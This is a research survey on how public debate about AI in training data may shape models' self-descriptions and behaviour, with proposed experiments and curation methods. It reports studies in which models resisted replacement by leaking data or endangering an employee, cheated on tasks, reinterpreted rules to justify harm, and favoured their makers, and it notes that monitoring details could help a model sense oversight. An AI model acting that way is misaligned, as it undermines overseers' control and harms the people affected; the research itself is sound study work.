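The largest model in Šekrst's study had 1.4 billion parameters, and the only one traced through post-training had about 1 billion. Commercial assistants are much larger and have more elaborate post-training. A more capable base model might connect what it reads about AI to itself before post-training begins, or describe itself consistently when the question changes. Repeating the same test items on Olmo 3 would help settle both points, and the counts could come from its actual pretraining data instead of a stand-in.

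Some tools for tracing a model's statements to its training data already exist. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches the full training data of models up to OLMo 2 32B for exact matches to their answers, usually within seconds. The software developer Simon Willison found that it also works with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3-Think when he used it on a biography of himself. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) covers how versions of OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters state their confidence, which is a simple kind of self-description.

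Searching training data for exact matches is much better at finding the source of a phrase than the source of a belief. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used this method on moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B and found little copying. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. A belief about AI that a model learned from many differently worded documents would be just as hard to trace this way.

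To test the content, researchers need models trained on different text about AI, such as the ones Tice's team trained. They could ask each model how often AI agents in general would deceive someone or resist shutdown, and then how often it would do so itself. If text about AI shapes the general theory, models trained on accounts of misaligned AI should predict more misbehaviour by AI agents than those trained on accounts of aligned AI. The models' answers about themselves would show how much of that difference remains despite the tendency to flatter.

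## Does the quality of the debate matter, apart from its message?

Training models on different accounts of AI could show whether a text's message affects a model's general picture of AI systems, but not whether the quality of its argument does. The experiments by Tice's team, OpenAI and Anthropic have the same limit, because they varied what the training text said about AI and not how well it was argued. No published experiment appears to have compared models trained on good and bad arguments for the same view of AI. Experiments with false facts, tweets, party politics and toxic forum posts provide indirect evidence, but their results are mixed.

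### The closest experiments

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) kept the claim in their training documents fixed and changed how the documents presented it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that all supported one false claim, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model direct questions, gave it tasks that depended on the claim, and had another model argue against it.

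In one comparison, the researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story in places, supported it only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders instead of names. Claude then revised them, targeting a different fault each time. Removing contradictions or stating the claim more directly made the model believe it substantially more. Making the documents look realistic had much less effect. In another comparison, it made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic, so the vocabulary may not be the reason.

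Consistency is part of arguing well, so this gives some support to the idea that quality matters. Directness is more ambiguous, because slogans are direct too. None of the versions kept a claim but removed the reasons for it, which is the difference a justification score would measure. When the second model pointed out contradictions, the trained models often argued back with supporting details from the documents, so they had learned some of the case for the claim as well as the claim itself. That result is encouraging for anyone who thinks models learn how to reason from what they read.

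In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four small models on real Twitter (now X) posts of varying quality, then briefly trained them to follow instructions. For one comparison, GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts into high-quality and junk. Posts counted as junk if they had superficial topics, such as conspiracy theories, or an attention-seeking style, such as clickbait. The labels matched human judgments 76% of the time.

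When it wrote out its reasoning, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 67.7% of a set of hard school science questions after training on the junk and 76.6% after training on the high-quality posts. But it still scored 77.6% after training on a mixture of 80% junk and 20% good posts, and AI debate makes up far less than 80% of any developer's training text. The personality results were erratic. On TRAIT, which Tice's team also used, the psychopathy score was 26 with good posts, 46 with junk and only 9 with the 80% mixture.

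A separate comparison selected posts by popularity and length, regardless of what they said. Training on short posts with more than 500 likes, shares and replies gave a score of 57.2% on the same questions, compared with 72.1% for long posts with no reactions. The model trained on popular posts often answered without reasoning first. Selecting by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points. This is another reason to be wary of using votes to choose training text, although 500 reactions is a much higher threshold than the three upvotes that Dolma required on Reddit.

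Neither comparison controlled for the posts' subject or stance. A conspiracy theory has a message as well as a style, so part of the damage may have come from the claims in the junk posts. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that careless text can change how a model reasons about unrelated questions.

### What political text shows

Politics is the best-studied case of models picking up opinions from training text. In an early experiment, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size. Each contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from Reddit or the news. The researchers removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, then scored each model's answers to 62 political statements on two scales from −10 to 10.

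Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score on the social scale from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer on more text did not push the models to the extremes.

Training on Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and training on news moved it by 0.64. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because Reddit users argue more about social controversies, while newspapers cover more economics. The gap was smaller on economic questions, at 0.90 for Reddit and 0.61 for news, which fits this explanation. The larger social shift therefore may not mean that rough forum argument influences a model more than edited prose does.

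Newer work looks at the text developers use to train models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six open datasets, including those behind Olmo 3, and used language models to label each document. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.66 to 1 in Olmo 3's midtraining data and by 6.28 to 1 in its example dialogues. The documents' stances on eight policy issues also correlated with the answers of the models trained on them, with an average correlation of 0.88.

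That figure is based on only eight issues and does not establish what caused the models' answers. The pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's answers would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on.

A controlled experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provides the causal evidence. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained three base models on eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers in steps of ten points. If a trained model gives the first group's answer to n₁ questions and the second group's to n₂, its agreement with the first group is

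agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

Suppose that 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer, and the trained model gives it to 180 of 200 questions and the Republican answer to the other 20. Its agreement is 0.9, so it has amplified the majority by 0.2. These numbers are invented, but all the models amplified the majority on questions that training had covered. On other questions they moved in the same direction, but by less. Letting the models reason before answering brought their agreement close to the proportion in the training data.

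When the models answered directly, they had learned from question-and-answer pairs that contained no arguments for either side. So a model can adopt a stance without reading any reasons for it, though reasons could still strengthen the effect or make it last.

Politics is a fair comparison in some ways, because people argue about both subjects in the same newspapers and forums, and a model is exposed to many incompatible opinions on each. But political positions come in bundles, so a model can predict a writer's views on migration from their left-wing posts about taxes. Views on AI are less predictable. For example, someone may expect human extinction but not worry about jobs. The podcast study also traced most disagreement over AI risk to forecasts and causal claims, while survey questions about policy are mostly about what people want. Finally, an argument about AI describes the model trained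 on it, so it could affect the model's self-description in a way that political text cannot. The political studies support the idea that a message carries over from text to model, but they don't test quality, because none compared a good case for a policy with a bad one.

### How models argue about AI risk

If public debate shapes how models reason about AI risk, their answers should resemble it. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so the models' answers can be compared with the researchers'.

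| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models roughly reproduce the middle of expert opinion, but not the disagreement among experts. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written, shaped by alignment training, and notes that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The amplification Liu's team measured could produce a similar narrowing if models settle on the most common answer in their training text. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More reasoning hardly changed a model's estimate, but raised the upper end of the range it gave as plausible.

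When asked for the most likely cause, models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competition between companies or countries in 10%. This matches the most common pessimistic mechanism on the podcast but is weak evidence that the models took their premises from the debate. They had to pick from four described causes, and loss of control is the obvious choice for an outcome as extreme as extinction. The options did not include the optimists' main reply, that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon.

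Nobody seems to have mapped the premises in models' own arguments about AI risk. Starting would be fairly easy, because Kauk has published more than 3,000 replies, each with a short explanation. Researchers could extract the premises with the method Koçak's team used on podcast guests, then check whether models leave out the same definitions and values that people do.

The 10% might also depend on the wording, since Kauk used a single English prompt. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that wording strongly affects how models choose between risky options. For example, a treatment that saves 200 of 600 patients can also be described as letting 400 die. When the researchers described options by their losses instead of their gains, the share of safe choices fell by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model.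 Their scenarios did not involve AI risk, and choosing an option is different from estimating a probability. Even so, researchers studying models' views on AI should ask the question in several ways.

Models' answers are much more favorable to AI when the subject is careers or money. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of their lists of recommendations, usually in first place. The models' salary estimates also rose by about 10% when the researchers replaced an ordinary job title with one related to AI and changed nothing else. In the real data, AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than similar jobs.

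Some models also discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than other models do. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found this in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, in a preregistered test of 21 models and 206 negative news stories. A model's account of AI risk may therefore depend partly on which company's AI is being discussed, which a general question about "future AI advances" would not reveal.

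*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) bears more directly on whether quality matters. The researchers gave models versions of the same CV that differed in the candidate's attitude to AI. Most models rated the sceptical version lower, even though it was professional and constructive and stressed checking and human oversight. However, the study tested how models judge text, not what they learn from it.

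A 10% chance of catastrophe is consistent with a very favorable view of AI careers, because a technology can be both lucrative and dangerous. The combination suggests that models have learned from advertising and career advice about AI as well as from warnings, though post-training could also explain some of the enthusiasm. These studies don't show what a better-argued debate would have changed.

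### When bad text makes a model easier to correct

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing toxic text from training data makes a better model. The researchers trained small Olmo models, with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The proportion from 4chan rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs at each level. The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including a written instruction to be respectful, preference training and steering (here, pushing the model's activations away from the direction associated with toxicity).

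These are the toxicity scores on one test, where 100 is the worst:

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after any of these corrections. Steering worked best when 4chan made up around 10% of the training data, and the benefit shrank at higher proportions. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text, while weak steering had very little effect on it.

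Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts than internal dimensions, so some must share. If vᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, they define its entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all *j* other than *i*.

If toxicity overlaps with another concept by 0.8, pushing a model one unit away from toxicity also shifts the other concept by 0.8 units, which may worsen unrelated writing. In a toy network, a concept overlapped less with others as its share of the training data rose. Results from larger models are consistent with this, since simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of the model whose training data included 4chan.

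The same might be true of bad argument. A model that has read plenty of sneering and slogans about AI may represent those habits clearly enough for post-training to suppress them. But this would help only if developers tried to suppress them. Without correction, the bad text made the model worse. Developers routinely train models to avoid abuse, but few are likely to reward a model specifically for answering the best objection to its view of AI.

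Xing's junk posts had the opposite effect. Their damage persisted even after ten times as much instruction training. One likely reason is timing. Li's team mixed toxic posts with clean text from the beginning, while Xing's team trained finished models on short bursts of junk. In Tice's experiment, documents about misaligned AI also did more harm when they came late in training. Another is that a developer can steer a model away from a tone more easily than restore a habit of reasoning.

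### Four predictions

The indirect evidence leaves room for at least four accounts of what a badly argued debate does to a model.

**Poor debate teaches models a caricature of AI.** A post that says only that AI will kill everyone and that doubters are idiots doesn't explain under what conditions AI would do so. A careful essay limits the prediction to systems with certain goals and abilities. A model trained on such posts might expect any AI to be hostile, while one trained on crude reassurance might expect no AI to cause trouble. Even dismissive posts could spread the caricature, because a joke about people who fear Skynet still associates AI with Skynet.

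**Models can learn to discount poor text.** *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which a small model read definitions linking invented aliases to famous people. One random string marked true definitions and another marked false ones, and the model could tell which were true from questions and answers elsewhere in the training text. In a second stage, the model read new definitions with the same marks but no questions to check them against. It relied somewhat more on definitions with the string that had marked true ones, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

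A real debate gives a model much less to go on. Other documents rarely show whether a forecast about superintelligence was right, so the model would have to learn from other subjects that sneering writers are often wrong. Slocum's team looked for a similar effect with apparently credible and less credible sources and found none. Models also often fail to ignore a weak source when told to. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised a reliable source and a Reddit post after being told to disregard unreliable material. The Reddit post influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries, depending on the model and the other source. Both sources were in the prompt, though, and a model might treat training text differently.

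The discount may also be partial. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on reactions to everyday events, written as if by someone with a particular belief, such as that they are incapable. They then counted how often the models chose that belief on a questionnaire about other things. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers expressing the belief rose by 22 percentage points when the reactions were the model's own replies, by 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and by 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Presenting the reactions as an exercise therefore halved their influence. A model that recognises a forum post as bad reasoning may likewise absorb some of what it says.

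A coherent essay might shape a model's expectations more than a rant with the same conclusion. Slocum's results on consistency support this, as does Anthropic's finding that responses with fuller reasons worked better than bare examples. If so, people who write carefully about AI risk would do the most to encourage the behaviour they fear with their best work, and the best optimistic essays would be the most helpful.

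**Argument may matter less than fiction.** A thriller shows an AI making choices, while a forum thread mostly discusses what one might do. If models learn a role from seeing a character play it, the quality of the threads would hardly matter. The evidence is mixed. Assistants have picked up traits from stories about people, but in Tice's experiment, novels rewritten to feature a kind AI had much less effect than documents focused on an AI's decisions.

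More than one of these could be true at once, perhaps for different outcomes. For example, a model could give little weight to the forecast in a sneering post and still learn to write in its tone.

### An experiment that could decide

A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects of quality and message. Researchers would take a set of forum threads about AI risk and rewrite each one four ways, as a good or poor case for an optimistic or pessimistic conclusion. This is how one invented comment about shutdown might look:

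| | Poor argument | Good argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | It'll fight the off switch. Anyone who has watched these companies for five minutes knows that, and the people who still deny it are fools or shills. | It'll fight the off switch, because it can't finish its task once it's off. Training might teach it to accept shutdown, but nobody can yet check that the lesson held. |
| Optimistic | It won't fight the off switch. Anyone who has used these programs for five minutes knows that, and the people who still worry about it are cranks. | It won't fight the off switch, because developers reward it for stopping when told. A strong goal could pull the other way, but tests would show that before release. |

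All four are about the same length and express equal confidence in their conclusions. Keeping them matched would be the hardest part. Good arguments include concessions, so a good pessimistic thread can easily be less pessimistic than a poor one. People who don't know the purpose of the study should therefore rate how strongly each version supports its conclusion, and the researchers should discard sets whose ratings differ. They should also match how often the versions describe an AI misbehaving, since Tice's results suggest that such descriptions can have their own effect.

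The match can never be perfect, because reasons are part of the content. Only the good pessimistic comment tells a model why an AI would resist. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments to improve them, does not set a universal standard of quality and notes that an argument with false premises can still convince people. A narrow standard would be enough for this experiment. Researchers could score justification and respect for counterarguments, as in the DQI, and allow only factual claims they have checked. *CLEAR* covers texts by a single author, and threads would be harder to rewrite because the replies must still answer one another.

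The next step is to train matched models from the same base model, each on the same number of tokens. A control model would be trained on threads of the same length about an unrelated subject, such as gardening. This would show whether any effect came from extra training alone, which OpenAI's experiment left open. All the models would then get the same post-training and be tested before and after it.

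The tests should cover the three outcomes separately:

- For self-description, ask each model how often it would deceive someone or resist shutdown, and how often capable AI agents in general would.
- For risk reasoning, ask it to argue about specific dangers, then count the premises it gives and the objections it answers.
- For behaviour, give it tasks in which it could cheat or ignore an instruction to stop.

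What a model learns to say about itself can affect what it does. In Wu's experiment, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly.

Suppose the experiment produces the following invented results for the question about AI agents in general. Each figure is the percentage of situations in which a model predicts that the agent would misbehave. The control model scores 40%.

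| | Poor argument | Good argument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 36 | 28 | 32 |
| Pessimistic | 44 | 52 | 48 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The main effect of stance is the difference between the row averages, 48 − 32 = 16 points. The main effect of quality is the difference between the column averages, 40 − 40 = 0. Someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that quality doesn't matter. But among the good arguments, stance makes a difference of 52 − 28 = 24 points, and among the poor ones only 44 − 36 = 8. The interaction is the gap between those two differences:

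(52 − 28) − (44 − 36) = 16 points.

In this example, good argument triples the effect of the message, in whichever direction the message points.

Risk reasoning could show a different pattern. These invented figures give the percentage of a model's arguments that answer an objection:

| | Poor argument | Good argument |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 20 | 50 |
| Pessimistic | 22 | 52 |

Quality has a main effect of 51 − 21 = 30 points here, stance has one of only 2, and the interaction is zero. Training on good arguments from either side would have taught models to answer objections, whatever the models came to expect of AI. Together, the two tables would mean that better debate improves how models reason about risk but also strengthens whatever expectations it contains.

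The four accounts predict different results for the first test. Using invented numbers again, they might look like this:

| Account | Optimistic, poor | Optimistic, good | Pessimistic, poor | Pessimistic, good | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricature | 28 | 36 | 52 | 44 | −16 |
| Discounting | 39 | 32 | 41 | 48 | +14 |
| Good arguments carry further | 36 | 28 | 44 | 52 | +16 |
| Fiction matters more | 39 | 39 | 41 | 41 | 0 |

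A negative interaction would favour the caricature account. A result near zero would fit the fiction account only if another model, trained on the same amount of fiction about hostile AI, scored well above 41.

Models might discount text that looks unreliable, or good arguments might influence them more. These two explanations predict almost the same numbers, so a positive interaction would not distinguish them. A follow-up could separate tone from reasoning by adding polite comments that give no reasons and rude comments that argue well. Under the first explanation, rudeness should weaken the effect of even a well-reasoned comment. Under the second, the rude comment should have nearly the full effect and the polite one very little.

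One training run for each version would not be enough. If scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of σ, and there are *n* runs for each version, the standard error is σ/√n for a main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. The real σ is unknown, but if it were 4 points, the 16-point interaction would have a standard error of 8 points with one run each, so the result would be barely convincing. Five runs each would reduce the standard error to about 3.6 points.

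Running each of the four versions and the control five times would take 25 runs. An extra training stage on Tice's models costs roughly $100, so the processor time would cost about $2,500. Writing 500 million tokens for each of the five conditions would add about $1,250 at the price his team paid. The human ratings and the post-training would cost extra. A realistic test of behaviour would need larger models.

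AI debate would also make up a far larger share of the training text than it does of the web. If the result were positive, researchers would therefore need to run a second round with the threads diluted by ordinary text, perhaps to 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the tokens. If the interaction vanished while the share of debate was still well above that in real training data, the quality of public debate could matter in principle but have no noticeable effect on the models people use.

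## What could data curation do, and what would it cost?

Developers can remove AI debate from the web text they train a model on, change how often the model reads it, label or rewrite it, or add documents of their own. Authors can also ask developers to leave a page out. Researchers have tested several of these methods on toxic text or on documents about a model's intended values. Nobody appears to have tested selecting arguments about AI risk for their quality, so we can only infer its likely effects from that work.

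### Removing text about AI

The simplest option is to leave the subject out of the training data. An early proposal, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, suggested dropping LessWrong, other alignment forums, and machine-learning papers. The purpose was to keep models from learning how they work and how people would try to catch a misaligned system, not to improve what models expect of AI. The proposal argued that developers might gain a lot of safety this way with almost no loss of general ability.

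Tice's blocklist reduced misaligned choices, but by much less than adding documents about well-behaved AI did. *Alignment Pretraining* still makes a case for narrower removal. For example, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching, and adding documents about honest AI systems would not remove that knowledge. The paper suggests adding good examples, putting existing discussions of misalignment in a better context, and removing only the most harmful text.

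Narrow removal requires a program that can identify the unwanted pages, and the most accurate ones are expensive to run on a whole corpus. When Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the harmful text with an F1 score of 0.96 but was too expensive to use on everything. The company instead used a small model trained for the task, which scored 0.94. That was only slightly less accurate, but judging whether a page argues well is probably harder than judging whether it explains a weapon.

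The main objection to removal is that a model may fail to recognise a danger it has never read about. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. After ordinary safety training, followed by some harmless training on mathematics problems, the model trained on all the web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one trained only on pages rated 0 complied with 43.8%. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found that their least safe base model was the one trained only on safe pages. The excluded pages covered subjects such as fraud and harassment, so the result may not carry over to AI risk, but it is a reason for caution.

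Removing arguments about AI risk from training data could also make a model less useful. To help researchers look for deception in another system, or to answer officials' questions about a proposed AI law, a model needs information about how AI systems can fail. A developer could supply some of this information later, through post-training or a search tool, but that would leave out most of the long disagreement over which facts matter.

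### Weighting threads by how well people argue

Instead of deleting a thread, a developer can change how often the model reads it, as Olmo 3's developers already do with general quality scores. A version for arguments about AI risk might work like this:

1. Find the threads. A keyword search picks out pages that mention AI, and a small classifier separates debates about risk from product reviews and programming questions. Tice's blocklist flagged about 47 billion of 500 billion tokens. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, it would cost about $4,700 to have a language model read those pages and $50,000 to have it read the whole corpus.
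2. Keep each exchange whole. A LessWrong post has about 20 comments on average, which makes a thread of roughly 3,400 words, or 4,200 tokens. Tice's models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time during pretraining but 16,384 during midtraining. For models like these, whole threads belong in midtraining.
3. Score every comment. A language model reads the thread up to that point and rates the comment for justification and for respect toward counterarguments, while human coders check a sample. For all of LessWrong, this means reading at least 2.7 billion tokens, because the model rereads the earlier conversation each time. At the same assumed price, that would cost about $270.
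4. Check the scores for stance bias by scoring pairs of comments that argue equally well for opposite conclusions.
5. Set the weights. For example, the model could read every well-argued thread twice and only half of the poorly argued ones.
6. Train a small model on the weighted threads, and another on the same threads with the weights shuffled at random. The second model shows how much of any change comes from repetition alone.
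7. Test both models' self-descriptions, risk reasoning and behaviour.

The check for stance bias matters because a scorer that rates one side too highly changes the message as well as the quality. Suppose a corpus has 600 worried threads and 400 reassuring ones, all the same length, and half the threads on each side are well argued. Well-argued threads get a weight of 2 and poorly argued ones a weight of 0.5. An even-handed scorer gives both sides an average weight of 1.25, so the balance stays the same. A biased scorer rates 70% of the worried threads as good but only 40% of the reassuring ones. The average weights are then

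worried: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55

reassuring: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.10.

Multiplying these by the number of threads gives the effective size of each side:

| | Worried | Reassuring | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Even-handed scorer | 750 | 500 | 60% |
| Biased scorer | 930 | 440 | 68% |
| Biased scorer, "poor" threads deleted | 420 | 160 | 72% |

The developer tried to improve the quality of the debate, but a bias in the curation made the corpus more pessimistic. The opposite bias would make it more optimistic.

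Such a bias could arise unintentionally. For example, a scorer that rewards length will tend to rate the worried side higher, because scholars have set out its case more fully. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) cites earlier findings that filtering can amplify social biases by making training data less varied.

A developer could restore the original balance by multiplying the worried threads' weights by 600/930 and the reassuring threads' weights by 400/440. But if people on one side really do argue better, this correction hides a true difference. The matched pairs help show whether the scorer is biased. If it scores both versions of the same argument equally, a gap between the sides in the real threads probably reflects how people argued. If it consistently scores one version lower, the gap is at least partly due to bias.

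Even with a fair scorer, giving more weight to careful warnings could improve a model's reasoning about risk while also teaching it to expect misaligned AI, if good arguments make a model more likely to adopt their conclusions. A developer would need to test for both effects. The extra weight might also have no visible effect, because specialist forums supply so little of the training text.

### Labelling and rewriting poor text

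A label lets a model learn from bad text without treating it as an example to follow. Korbak and colleagues tried this on models with 124 million parameters. A classifier scored each sentence of the training data for toxicity, and the researchers put one special token before acceptable sentences and another before toxic ones. The model therefore learned two distributions,

P(text | acceptable) and P(text | toxic),

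and the researchers had it write only from the first, by starting it off with the token for acceptable text. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels. The same classifier labelled the training text and judged the results, so the improvement partly reflects how well the model learned that classifier's standard.

Maini and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite pages rated moderately harmful as explanations that kept the facts and added context. For instance, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Adding the rewritten pages to the safe ones reduced compliance with harmful requests from 43.8% to 33.6%. For the worst pages, the researchers created dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why, which lowered the rate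 to 25.1%. Articles about the ethics of such requests lowered it to 20.0%.

The team describes these articles as the most valuable addition, because they teach a model why something is harmful. But the refusals reduced the rate by 8.5 percentage points and the articles by 5.1. The team added each kind of text on top of the previous ones, so the articles alone might have had a different effect.

Finally, the researchers scattered warning tokens through the harmful pages. While the finished model wrote, a search program dropped the continuations most likely to lead to a warning token. This brought the rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tokens only in post-training.

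Labelling and rewriting do not seem to make models less capable. Sam and colleagues introduced these methods at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. Average scores on seven ability tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model trained with the methods from the start scored highest. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when the methods began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With the search program, starting at the beginning worked best.

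In a thread about AI risk, a label could mark a comment as giving no reasons. Rewriting could turn "only an idiot doubts that it will resist shutdown" into a report that one commenter predicted that the AI would resist shutdown, insulted anyone who disagreed and gave no reason. This would keep the claim while showing that it was unsupported. However, rewriting would turn much of the debate into machine-written summaries, and a careless rewriter might add reasons the commenter never gave, making a bad argument look like a good one. Labeling poor arguments could also discourage a model from using slang or personal stories if these tend to appear alongside them.

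Labelling a claim as unsupported may not work either. Baines and colleagues cite work by Harry Mayne and others showing that models can fail to learn negations from their training documents. O'Brien and colleagues used a marked context, which at best reduced the rate of risky advice elsewhere from 49% to 21%. But unmarked instructions that resembled the marked ones brought some of the behaviour back. A plain written instruction during later training worked better than the specially prepared documents.

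### Adding well-argued documents

Developers can also write new documents for a model to learn from and leave the existing debate as it is. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues first trained models on text about the values in a specification, a document describing how a model should behave, and then on example conversations.

In one demonstration of the method, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to support for America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. The conversations fitted either explanation, and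 the earlier documents determined which one each copy generalised from.

For a more serious test, Li's team wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers then put models in charge of a company's email. While working, each model discovered that the company might replace it, and had a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. These are the average rates of misaligned behaviour:

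| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents came to 41 million tokens, which would cost about $20 at the price Tice's team paid for synthetic text, although good documents may cost more to write. Models trained on them needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reach similar results. With enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, but by then both versions misbehaved so rarely that the test could no longer measure a difference between them.

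Another comparison in the study is more directly relevant to the quality of argument. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules until it was as long as the explained version. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed ones and 2% with the explanations.

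Explaining the reasons for a rule therefore seems to help a model apply it as intended. This fits Anthropic's results with fuller ethical explanations better than it fits Khursheed's experiment, where reasons made little difference. But Khursheed rewarded models for breaking the rules, and that may outweigh even a good explanation.

Baines and colleagues got weaker results when they tested how far documents can teach behaviour that later examples don't demonstrate. They invented a programming language, Python 4, with eight odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The models read documents about all eight rules and then trained on examples that used only four. As this training went on, the models followed the other four rules less often. In the voyage task, the documents raised the rate at which a model followed the charter by about 34 percentage points after training on examples,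 but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In a version with reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

Favourable documents may also teach a model to describe itself as better than it is. Suppose a model predicts that it will cheat on 10% of tasks and actually cheats on 25%. After training on thousands of documents about honest AI systems, it predicts 2% and cheats on 20%. Its behaviour has improved by 5 points, but the gap between its prediction and its behaviour has grown from 15 points to 18. These figures are invented, but models already tend to predict better behaviour for themselves than for other AI systems. Developers should measure this gap as well as the behaviour.

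One reply is that good documents can be unflattering. They could report how often real models cheat in tests, explain why training sometimes fails, and set out the best arguments on both sides about what more capable systems might do. However, Turner's hypothesis predicts that even accurate descriptions of an AI cheating will encourage cheating. Explaining why the cheating was wrong and how people discovered it might prevent this, but nobody seems to have tested whether such documents make a model's self-description more accurate without making its behaviour worse.

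### Letting authors opt out

Authors can also try to keep their own writing out of training data. A site can use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, require readers to log in, or add a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that marks the page for developers to exclude. A forum could let members apply these measures to a single post by ticking a box.

These measures are easy to adopt but unreliable. Crawlers may ignore a request not to collect a page, other sites may copy the post, and pages that Common Crawl has already archived stay in its old releases. Text-extraction software may also delete a hidden canary string, so developers have to look for the string before extracting the text.

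If opt-outs worked, they could make the debate left in training data worse. Suppose half of 100 posts about AI risk are careful and half are careless. If writers opt out 40% of the careful posts and 10% of the careless ones, 30 careful and 45 careless posts remain, and the careful share drops from 50% to 40%. People who worry about how their writing affects models may well be more careful than average, just as news outlets with high factual ratings block crawlers more often than those with low ratings.

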